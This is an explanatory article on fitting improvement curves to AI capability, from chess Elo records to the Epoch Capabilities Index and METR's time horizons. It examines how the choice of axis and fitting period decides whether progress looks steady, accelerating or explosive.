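# Fitting improvement curves to machine intelligence, and whether they predict a sudden jump

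## What is an improvement curve for machine intelligence?

An improvement curve relates the capability of AI systems to the resources people put into building them, or to the date. Researchers fit these curves to data on past systems, both to work out where progress came from and to forecast future progress.

Much of the interest in improvement curves comes from an argument over where they lead. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In January 2018 Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) published a reply based on the history of chess programs. Their computing power had grown exponentially for more than thirty years, while their ratings had risen linearly. The center argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, exponential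 improvement in the designer brings only linear improvement in the designs, so no intelligence explosion would follow. How strongly the chess record supports this argument depends on what the two axes measure.

### Capability, resources and time

The vertical axis shows a measure of capability, such as a chess rating, the share of questions a model answers correctly on a fixed test (a benchmark), or a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

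The horizontal axis shows either time or a resource. The most common choice of resource is computing power, but some curves use money or research effort. For research effort, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, count the people who work in relevant occupations alongside the stock of computing hardware.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and usually quote it in powers of ten.

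*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. It rises as methods and data improve. For example, if this year's methods reach last year's score with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. For example, a training run that uses 10²⁴ FLOP and methods three times as efficient as those of the reference date has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

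Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, depicts a gain in algorithmic efficiency as a shift of the whole curve to the left, so that the same capability takes less compute. This assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Some methods may reduce it by a larger factor in large training runs than in small ones. If so, the curve also gets steeper, and no single multiplier converts training compute into effective compute.

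An improvement curve can look very different depending on which resource the scores are plotted against. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) consider a developer whose budget never grows. That developer still gains effective compute every year, because chips deliver more operations per dollar and methods improve across the field. As a result, the developer's rising scores form a vertical line when plotted against spending, but an ordinary curve when plotted against effective compute.

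### Four shapes

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. A semi-log chart has one logarithmic axis and a log-log chart has two. In this section, y is capability, x is whatever is on the horizontal axis, and t is time, used for shapes that only make sense over time.

| Shape | Formula | Plain axes | Semi-log axes | Log-log axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
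| Logarithmic | y = a + b·log x | Climbs, then flattens without ever stopping | Straight if the horizontal axis is logarithmic | Bends downward |
| Power law | y = a·xᵏ | Bends upward if k is above 1, downward if k is between 0 and 1 | Bends downward if the vertical axis is logarithmic, upward if the horizontal one is | Straight, with slope k |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(gx) | Bends upward, ever more steeply | Straight if the vertical axis is logarithmic | Bends upward |
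| Hyperbolic | y = a / (T − t)ᵐ | Rises towards a vertical wall at date T | Bends upward even if the vertical axis is logarithmic | Bends upward; straight only against the time left before T |

A straight line on a semi-log chart shows exponential growth if the vertical axis is logarithmic. If the horizontal axis is logarithmic, the line shows that each equal step upward takes a multiple of the input that the previous step took. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) discusses a chart of the second kind that misled many readers. When OpenAI introduced o1, a model that uses extra compute to reason before it answers, the company showed accuracy on a mathematics exam rising in a straight line against compute. The compute axis was logarithmic (and had no numbers on it), so the line meant diminishing returns.

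A benchmark score capped at 100% cannot follow any of the four shapes forever. Fogelson and colleagues describe benchmarks as S-curves in the logarithm of compute. Between roughly 20% and 80%, an S-curve looks much like the logarithmic shape, so a chart that covers only that range will not show the ceiling.

Power laws with an exponent below 1 also have diminishing returns, but milder ones. Douglas and Verstyuk model the output of AI research as computing capital to the power 0.2 times the number of researchers to the power 0.8. If computing capital doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years, which doubles output if the number of researchers stays fixed, since 32 to the power 0.2 is 2. They observed about the same pace in AI papers and patents. This counts in the model's favour because they didn't tune the 0.2 to fit the curve, but took it from the share of research organisations'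 value added that does not go to payroll. However, papers and patents are a weak measure of capability, and the doubling time on machine-learning benchmarks was closer to three years.

The hyperbolic shape is the least familiar of the four and matters most to the idea of an explosion. It comes from the equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), in which the speed of growth depends on the current level of y. If B is zero, y grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If B is negative, the percentage falls as y rises, and y follows a power law in time. If B is positive, growth is hyperbolic. The percentage rises with y, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and y grows without limit as it approaches a finite date. With B = 1 and a first doubling of 8 years, the next doublings take 4 years, 2 years, 1 year and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 16 years.

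Coefficient Giving's *modeling the human trajectory* recounts how the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues drew attention to this property in 1960, using world population since the birth of Jesus. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population cannot be infinite, so a hyperbolic curve must stop describing it at some point before T, and a good fit to past data does not show when.

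### Chess and the logarithmic shape

Chess is the standard example of logarithmic returns because its records go back so far. Ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player 100 points above an opponent can expect to win about 64% of the time. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compiles a history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Over that period, the computing power programs used to search for moves during play, as distinct from training compute, grew about a hundred-million-fold. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 points per doubling. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had planned its hardware around a similar figure of 200 points per tenfold increase.

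A program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, and the tree widens at every turn. With ten possible moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. Ten times the computing power therefore lets the program look one turn further ahead.

A constant gain in points per doubling is only a rule of thumb. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring research productivity, relies on a speed-to-rating law for Stockfish, a leading chess engine, that implies about 99 points per doubling. Thompson and colleagues compared different programs across six decades, whereas the Stockfish law describes one engine made faster, so there is no reason to expect identical numbers. The gain per doubling also tends to shrink within a single engine as the search gets deeper.

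The logarithmic shape depends on the rating scale as much as on the programs. Elo is the logarithm of Bradley-Terry strength, which is defined so that a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a logarithmic law in Elo is therefore a power law in strength. A difference of 400 Elo points means a tenfold difference in strength, so the 242 points that come with ten times the computing power mean roughly four times the strength. The straight line in the Princeton reply would be an exponential curve if its vertical axis showed strength.

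### A curve over time is not a curve per unit of resource

A chart of machine intelligence against the date reflects both how much it improves with each unit of resources and how fast people add resources.

Suppose each tenfold rise in compute adds 10 points to some score, and compute grows fivefold a year. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is about 0.7, so the score rises about 7 points a year. If compute growth then slows to twofold a year, the score rises only about 3 points a year, because the logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. Ten times the compute still adds 10 points, but someone who plotted the score only against time would see the yearly gain fall by more than half and might wrongly conclude that the returns to compute had fallen.

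It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and miss a real fall in returns. Suppose returns fall to 7 points per tenfold increase in compute, but developers start increasing compute tenfold a year. The score keeps rising 7 points a year, so a chart of score against date doesn't show the fall.

Chess and Go come close to being a natural version of this example. Thompson and colleagues found almost the same return in both games, 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power for chess and 246 for Go. Yet chess programs gained 37.6 points a year and Go programs 84. Much of the difference lies in how fast the computing power grew: about 38% a year in chess, against a doubling every year in Go. (The comparison is loose, because the Go ratings start in the 1970s and the computing figures only in 1990, and computing power explains just half of the variation in Go ratings.)

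By the same figures, growth in computing power accounts for roughly 34 of the 37.6 points that chess programs gained each year. Computing power grew 38% a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, and each tenfold increase is worth 242 points. That leaves fewer than 4 points a year for everything else, including better software. This remainder looks too small, because Princeton CITP put the growth in the performance of chess algorithms on a par with the growth in hardware. Later programs had both faster machines and better software, so a simple regression on computing power attributes some of the software's contribution to the hardware.

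When compute grows exponentially over time, capability that rises with the logarithm of compute follows a straight line when plotted against the date, and capability that rises as a power of compute follows an exponential. An exponential trend over time is therefore not evidence that each extra unit of compute adds more capability than the last.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply this reasoning to current AI systems. They model the time horizon as a function of effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates, which fits a power law. They also assume that A improves only as fast as the compute available for experiments allows, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon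 if the returns are unchanged. OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Under those projections, the model reaches a one-month time horizon, at 50% reliability, in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend is simply extended.

As a check, they looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in compute but share training methods. On log-log axes, the time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They do not regard this as decisive, and they had to infer many of the time horizons from benchmark scores. The assumption about A matters more for the forecast. It rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing research keep speeding up progress while the amount of hardware and the number of human researchers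 stay fixed.

### Steady growth, acceleration and discontinuity

Growth is *steady* when a stated measure improves at a constant rate. The rate is the slope on whichever axes make the earlier record a straight line, so it is points per year for an Elo rating and doublings per year for a time horizon. A time horizon that doubles every seven months is therefore growing steadily, even though its curve steepens on linear axes. *Acceleration* is a lasting rise in the rate. A *discontinuity* is a single advance far above the previous trend, measured by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals.

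The invented score above rises 7 points a year. If it starts rising 10 points a year, progress has accelerated, even if no single system stands out. If instead one system scores 35 points above the trend, and the score then goes back to rising 7 points a year, there has been a discontinuity equal to five years of progress, but no acceleration.

Computer chess has had sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* identifies a jump in chess ratings in 2007 equal to a little over five years of earlier progress. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities.) *Estimating Idea Production* records another in 2020, when the developers of the chess program Stockfish added a small neural network to evaluate positions and its algorithmic efficiency jumped. The size of a jump depends on how one extends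 the earlier trend, which AI Impacts does by judgment. Someone who extends a straight line from the early part of an exponential will mistake its later steady growth for a discontinuity.

Evidence for one of these patterns is poor evidence for another. A long steady record gives some reason to expect the same rate next year if resources keep growing as before, but chess had such a record before 2007 and still jumped. A jump is weak evidence about the slope that follows it. A measured acceleration may come entirely from faster spending, as it would if the developers in the invented example raised compute growth from fivefold to tenfold a year. In that case, the acceleration would end when spending levelled off.

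For progress to accelerate as Good argued, the growth rate must rise with the level already reached, which means B must be positive. AI Impacts notes that a feedback loop in which AI improves AI would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, although it could have much the same effect on people living through it. The rarity of large jumps in the history of technology is therefore only weak evidence against Good's argument.

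## What can be put on the capability axis, and does it have real units?

The same chess record is a straight line in Elo points and an exponential curve in playing strength. To say whether capability is growing steadily or speeding up, we need an axis on which a step of a given size means the same amount of improvement everywhere. Statisticians call this an *interval scale*. In Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because its zero is set by convention. A *ratio scale*, such as weight, also has a true zero, so multiples make sense. An *ordinal scale*, such as finishing places in a race, gives only the order.

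Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability. If so, a chart can show that one system is better than another but not how much better, and words such as "exponential" describe the measure rather than the AI. The strength of this argument depends on how researchers construct each measure.

### Benchmark scores, Elo ratings and prediction loss

A raw benchmark score has a true zero and equal steps as a count of correct answers, but not as a measure of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Similarly, two strong models can both get nearly full marks on an easy test even if one is more capable. The effective range can also be narrower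 than 0% to 100%, because guessing earns 25% on four-option questions and mistakes in the answer key lower the highest possible score.

Between these limits, how much improvement a percentage point represents depends on which questions the test's designers chose. Suppose a test has 80 moderate questions of similar difficulty and 20 very hard ones. A slight improvement might raise a model's score from 20% to 70%, while getting from 80% to 90% might take a far larger one. Some designers also choose questions with current models in mind. HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, filtered its problems against the best language models of the time, so those models scored low by design.

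Elo ratings come closer to having real units. A 100-point lead gives the same expected result whether the weaker player is rated 200 or 3,000, and the underlying strengths have a true zero, so one can be a multiple of another. People also use Elo to rate chatbots, by having users vote on which of two answers is better. However, the units measure winning, and how often the better contestant wins depends on the contest as well as the contestants. Lewis gives the example of a worker who is 10% more productive than her rival. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire her, while one who can only detect differences of 50% will choose almost at random. Her Elo rating for winning jobs would be much higher with the first employer, though she is no more productive. This hardly matters in chess, where being good mostly means winning, but it matters more in programming, where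 an answer that nearly always wins the vote may be only slightly better.

Prediction loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. A loss of 3 bits means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 1 in 8, and a loss of 2 bits means 1 in 4.

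Bits are real units with a true zero, although no model can reach zero loss because text is never completely predictable. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time. Reaction time also has real units and correlates weakly with intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent. Similarly, a small fall in loss could bring a large improvement in some skill, or no noticeable improvement.

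### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model, so researchers can compare models that have never taken the same test and follow progress after individual benchmarks become too easy. The method resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate a student's ability and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) had already applied the theory to AI, with AI systems as the examinees and tasks such as games as the questions.

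Ho and colleagues describe the method behind the ECI. Its central equation is:

score = logistic(a(C − D)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose C equals D scores 50%.
- a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If all the questions are about equally hard, a is large, and a small gain in capability takes a model from a low score to a high one.

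The researchers observe only the scores, and use a computer to find the values of C, D and a that together best reproduce them. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks. Models with scores on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, which puts the two on the same scale. The calculation uses neither release dates nor compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores and the assumed curve.

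The zero and the unit are both arbitrary. Adding 10 to every C and every D changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every a. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which gives GPT-5 a capability of about 2.65. On the published index (ECI), which uses different anchors, GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) builds a similar index for mathematics and matches it to the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The ratio of 150 to 130 therefore does not measure how many times more capable GPT-5 is than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

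Arbitrary zeros and units are harmless on an interval scale, as Celsius shows. The spacing is a more serious problem. Take a benchmark with a slope of 1:

| C − D | Score | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |

On a logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% counts as the same improvement as going from 73% to 88%, because each step multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability, the second step would be only about two-thirds as large as the first, since it gains 15 percentage points rather than 23.

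Ho and colleagues tried this alternative, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well. The data therefore give no reason to prefer one spacing over the other.

This choice makes little difference to the broad shape of the ECI chart. Lewis finds a similar shape even after replacing each model's ECI score with its place in the ranking. He is more worried by the assumption that benchmark curves differ only in position and slope. Giving each model a single number is also a simplification. Claude models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several do worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Some of Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Adding more programming benchmarks would therefore raise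 Claude models' scores relative to those of Gemini models, even if the models themselves didn't change.

The spacing is hard to check. For example, when Ho and colleagues added data from before 2023, they estimated a gap of about 0.6 units between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about 1 unit between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although many users had found the earlier advance more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the early data are too sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later advance less noticeable. Lewis replies that the modelling assumptions largely determine the sizes of the gaps, so there was little reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

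### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, uses a unit from outside the test, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, most of them in software. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. One of the harder ones takes about eight hours and involves writing code for graphics chips to make a program for testing financial trades much faster.

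To time the tasks, METR recruited professionals with about five years' experience on average and recorded more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length. They then had each AI system attempt each task about eight times and fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

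probability of success = logistic(b(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the system's time horizon, and b sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%. The equation has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. The main difference is that Ho and colleagues infer difficulty from AI scores, whereas METR measures it by timing people.

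A system with a one-hour time horizon succeeds on half of the tasks that take humans an hour, so it can't do an hour of human work reliably. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the ratio is five, the same system succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) praises human time as a common unit for very different kinds of task. But the time a task takes depends on who does it. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to make fixes to METR's own software. If METR had timed people who took ten times as long on every task, every horizon would be ten times longer and the doubling time would stay the same. If the ratio differed between short and long tasks, however, the trend would change.

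The timings are least reliable for long tasks, which matter most for the newest systems. METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, but had measured human times for only 5 of these long tasks. In a later note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in task lengths might cut the 50% horizons of the best systems by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

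METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On all 12 measures they used, their models also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a version of METR's method did, although some of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty.

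Nguyen and Fithian's model gives each system an ability score, then converts it into minutes. When they plotted the unconverted scores and rescaled the axis to match, the chart was almost identical to METR's. So METR's straight line may be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of human minutes.

Two other findings support this. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons calculated from the overall success rate alone were usually within 25% of those from the full method. Lewis finds that the share of tasks completed rises by about six percentage points with each doubling of the time horizon. One would expect this if task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, because each doubling in task length then covers about the same share of the tasks.

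### The same progress on two axes

The ECI and the time horizon give very different impressions when their charts stand side by side, with a straight line on one and a steepening curve on the other. But they can describe exactly the same progress. Suppose that the ECI of the best system rises 15 points a year and its time horizon doubles every four months. There are three doublings in a year, so 5 ECI points equal one doubling. If the best system starts with an invented score of 140 and a horizon of one hour, its progress looks like this:

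| Month | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1 hour |
| 4 | 145 | 2 hours |
| 8 | 150 | 4 hours |
| 12 | 155 | 8 hours |
| 24 | 170 | 64 hours |

The ECI rises 15 points each year, while the horizon rises 7 hours in the first year and 56 in the second. Anyone with one column can work out the other, since the horizon in hours is 2 to the power (ECI − 140)/5.

Ho and colleagues found a close but imperfect relation between their capability estimates and the logarithm of the time horizon, with a straight line explaining 85% of the variation. On their original scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to the horizon doubling about every four months.

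Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before it looks for acceleration, so a constant doubling time counts as steady progress. The same trend would count as acceleration if the horizon were measured in hours.

Lewis thinks that measuring the horizon in hours exaggerates recent progress. By METR's estimates, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, so that upgrade added more minutes than all earlier progress combined. This happens with any quantity that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. He suggests that the exponential trend may reflect how long tasks take people rather than how AI improves. If the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, a system whose ability improves steadily will show an exponential rise in its horizon.

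The best argument for using plain hours is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much. Lewis finds this reasonable but doubts that task length tracks economic value closely. He considers money the least bad measure because it is closest to what people care about. Money has a true zero and equal steps, but that doesn't make a trend safe to extend. According to one reply to Lewis's essay, if recent trends continued, the revenue of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

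### Which claims survive a change of scale?

Lewis's argument starts with the inference from test results to the trait that a test measures. The spacing of ECI scores depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same kind of curve. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. The argument then turns to the inference from that trait to general capability. In the simplest version of item response theory, in which all questions have the same slope, one unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. This is a true interval scale, but it measures the ability to answer those questions, and nobody knows how to convert it into a measure of general capability.

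To see how much would be lost, suppose that Lewis is right and only the order can be trusted. One may then stretch or squeeze any part of the axis as long as no two models change places. Some claims survive this and others do not:

| Claim | Survives? |
|---|---|
| Model A outscores model B | Yes |
| A freely downloadable model first matched GPT-4 on a certain date | Yes |
| One developer reaches each level six months after another | Yes |
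| Reaching last year's best score now takes a third of the compute | Yes |
| Progress is linear, or exponential | No |
| Progress has accelerated | No |
| One advance was twice as large as another | No |

The claims that don't depend on how the capability scale is spaced are those that compare models at the same level. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency hold performance fixed, so they are more reliable than claims about how fast capability is growing. But researchers rarely find many models at exactly the same level. Ho and colleagues' main estimate of algorithmic efficiency assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so it still depends on the spacing of their scale.

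Rescaling an index can easily create or remove acceleration. Suppose an index rises 10 points a year until it reaches 140, and 15 points a year after that. Shrinking every step above 140 by a third would make the rise a steady 10 points a year without changing the ranking, though one would need a reason to shrink those steps.

Lewis suggests that the ECI and the time horizon may both show an acceleration around 2024 because the later tests were better at picking up the particular improvements that developers were making. Developers were then introducing reasoning models such as o1, while researchers were introducing many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. The newer benchmarks had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. METR's suite has a similar change in tests, between the tasks that take seconds and the longer ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from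 conclusive, since the newer benchmarks may simply separate models better, which the slope in the equation already allows for.

Epoch AI found acceleration in the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and its mathematics index. It found none in an index based on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Lewis thinks this fits his explanation, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallower slope. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions, and notes that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Neither explanation establishes whether AI progress sped up outside mathematics and programming.

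The choice of axis matters just as much for a sudden jump. Suppose that, at month 12 in the example above, a developer releases a system with a horizon of 64 hours instead of 8. On the ECI, it is 15 points ahead, or one year of progress. Its horizon is 56 hours longer, which looks like eight years of progress at the previous year's rate of 7 hours per year. Counting how long other developers take to catch up would avoid the problem, but that is only possible once they have caught up.

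In the equation for explosive growth, dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), the value of B also depends on how y is measured. In the example, B is 0 if y is the horizon in hours, because its percentage growth is constant. B is −1 if y is the ECI, which gains the same number of points each year. Anyone who bases a forecast on B therefore has to say which measure they used. Some differences between curves remain after taking logarithms. A hyperbolic curve still goes to infinity at the same date, because the logarithm of a quantity grows without limit when the quantity does.

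Forecasting is still possible if Lewis is right. The date when a system first completes half of all month-long software tasks is the same on every scale. A forecaster can choose the scale on which past progress looks simplest, extend the line, and check whether later systems fall on it. Some scales are also more plausible than others. Lewis accepts that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in, for example, the ECI raised to the power of 250. But hours and the logarithm of hours are both reasonable choices, and switching from the logarithm to hours turns steady progress into an exponential.

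### Emergent abilities

An earlier version of this dispute was about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper collected many examples, including arithmetic, in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rose sharply.

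Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

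| Accuracy per token | Exact ten-token answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 is a large improvement, but it raises the exact score by only 11 percentage points, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 raises it by 25. The exact score also hides early progress. On a test with 200 questions, a model that gets half its tokens right would most likely get no whole answer right, and so would score no better than a model that produces nonsense.

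Per-token accuracy isn't always the better measure. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with nine out of ten digits right, so for that person the sharp rise in exactly correct answers is real. The same improvement in the model is sudden when measured by whole answers and gradual when measured by tokens. Whether the rise could have been predicted is a separate question, because the amount of compute at which a model first gets half its answers exactly right is the same on either scale.

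Later work supports part of each side's case. According to Ho and colleagues, Schaeffer and others found in a 2025 paper that how well compute predicts benchmark performance depends on the metric. Ho and colleagues add that forecasts are especially difficult before scores reach the steep part of the curve. But Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their prediction loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scores. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains many of the sudden jumps, but probably not all.

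The same arithmetic may help explain why time horizons grow exponentially. Lewis compares a long task to a chain of short ones that must all succeed. A system that fails 1% of its steps has an even chance of completing about 69 in a row. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% doubles that to about 138, although accuracy per step rises only from 99% to 99.5%. Real systems don't follow this model exactly, because they can sometimes notice and correct a mistake. Kwa and colleagues found that newer systems were much better at this and repeated failed actions far less often, so some of the growth in time horizons may come from recovering after errors rather than making fewer of them.

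## How are trends fitted, and how far does the fit decide the forecast?

Forecasters usually start by drawing a straight line through the scores of past systems, then extend it forward. The forecast depends on which systems and years they include and what kind of curve they fit. For METR's time horizon, the choice of starting year alone changes a one-year forecast almost fivefold.

### Fitting the line

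Researchers first choose which systems to include, usually only those that beat every earlier system on release, because they want to know how fast the best AI is improving. This tends to make the scores slightly too high, since a system can set a record partly through luck on the test.

They then choose a scale on which past progress looks roughly straight. Epoch AI uses the ECI as it is, while METR takes the logarithm of the time horizon and fits this equation:

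log h = β₀ + β₁d

Here h is a system's time horizon and d is its release date. The fitted β₀ and β₁ are the values that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data. The doubling time is log 2 divided by β₁. With natural logarithms, a slope of 0.0053 per day gives 0.693 / 0.0053, or about 131 days. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons themselves, so it found the exponential growth rather than assuming it.

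METR calculates an interval for the doubling time by redoing the whole fit many times, each time on a set of tasks drawn at random from the existing ones, with some repeated and others left out. The interval shows how much the doubling time depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. It doesn't account for the choice of years or the possibility that the trend will change after the last data point.

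A test for a break checks whether the slope changed partway through the trend. In an early check, Kwa and colleagues left out the shortest tasks and found that the growth rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019–2025. They had few recent systems to measure, and the result changed as more came out.

### Three doubling times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three periods, on both its old task suite and its new, larger one. The last two columns below extend the new suite's trends for one year from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and has an estimated horizon of 320 minutes.

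| Systems released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in one year | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

The forecasts range from half a 40-hour work week to more than two. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives 26 to 57 hours. The forecasts from the other two periods both fall outside that range, so the choice of period matters more here than the uncertainty within it. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, which becomes 20 to 84 hours after a year of doubling every 131 days.

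Some of the apparent speed-up comes from changing the tasks. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper, although the systems are the same. METR did not retest any system from before 2023, so the 196-day figure combines estimates from the old and new suites.

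A trend fitted to a shorter period is more relevant if the pace has changed, but it relies on fewer systems. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's test, accepts that the trend is visible over several years but not over shorter periods. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the clearly more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, yet the uncertainty intervals for their time horizons overlap substantially. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the leading systems of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and the test had only 14 tasks in that range. In a note for METR (2026), a main author of the original time-horizon paper wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

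Even a well-measured recent trend may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the January update, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year but expected it to return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. The essay argued that developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and could not keep doing so once it took up a large share of their computing power.

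### What METR measured next

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains a mistake in how METR fitted each system's success curve, which it corrected in March 2026. The mistake made the curves slightly too shallow. For a strong system, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so recent systems' horizons were too long. The correction lowered them by up to 20%, and Opus 4.5's fell from 320 minutes to 293. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest of the three rates, so the mistake made little difference to the overall trend.

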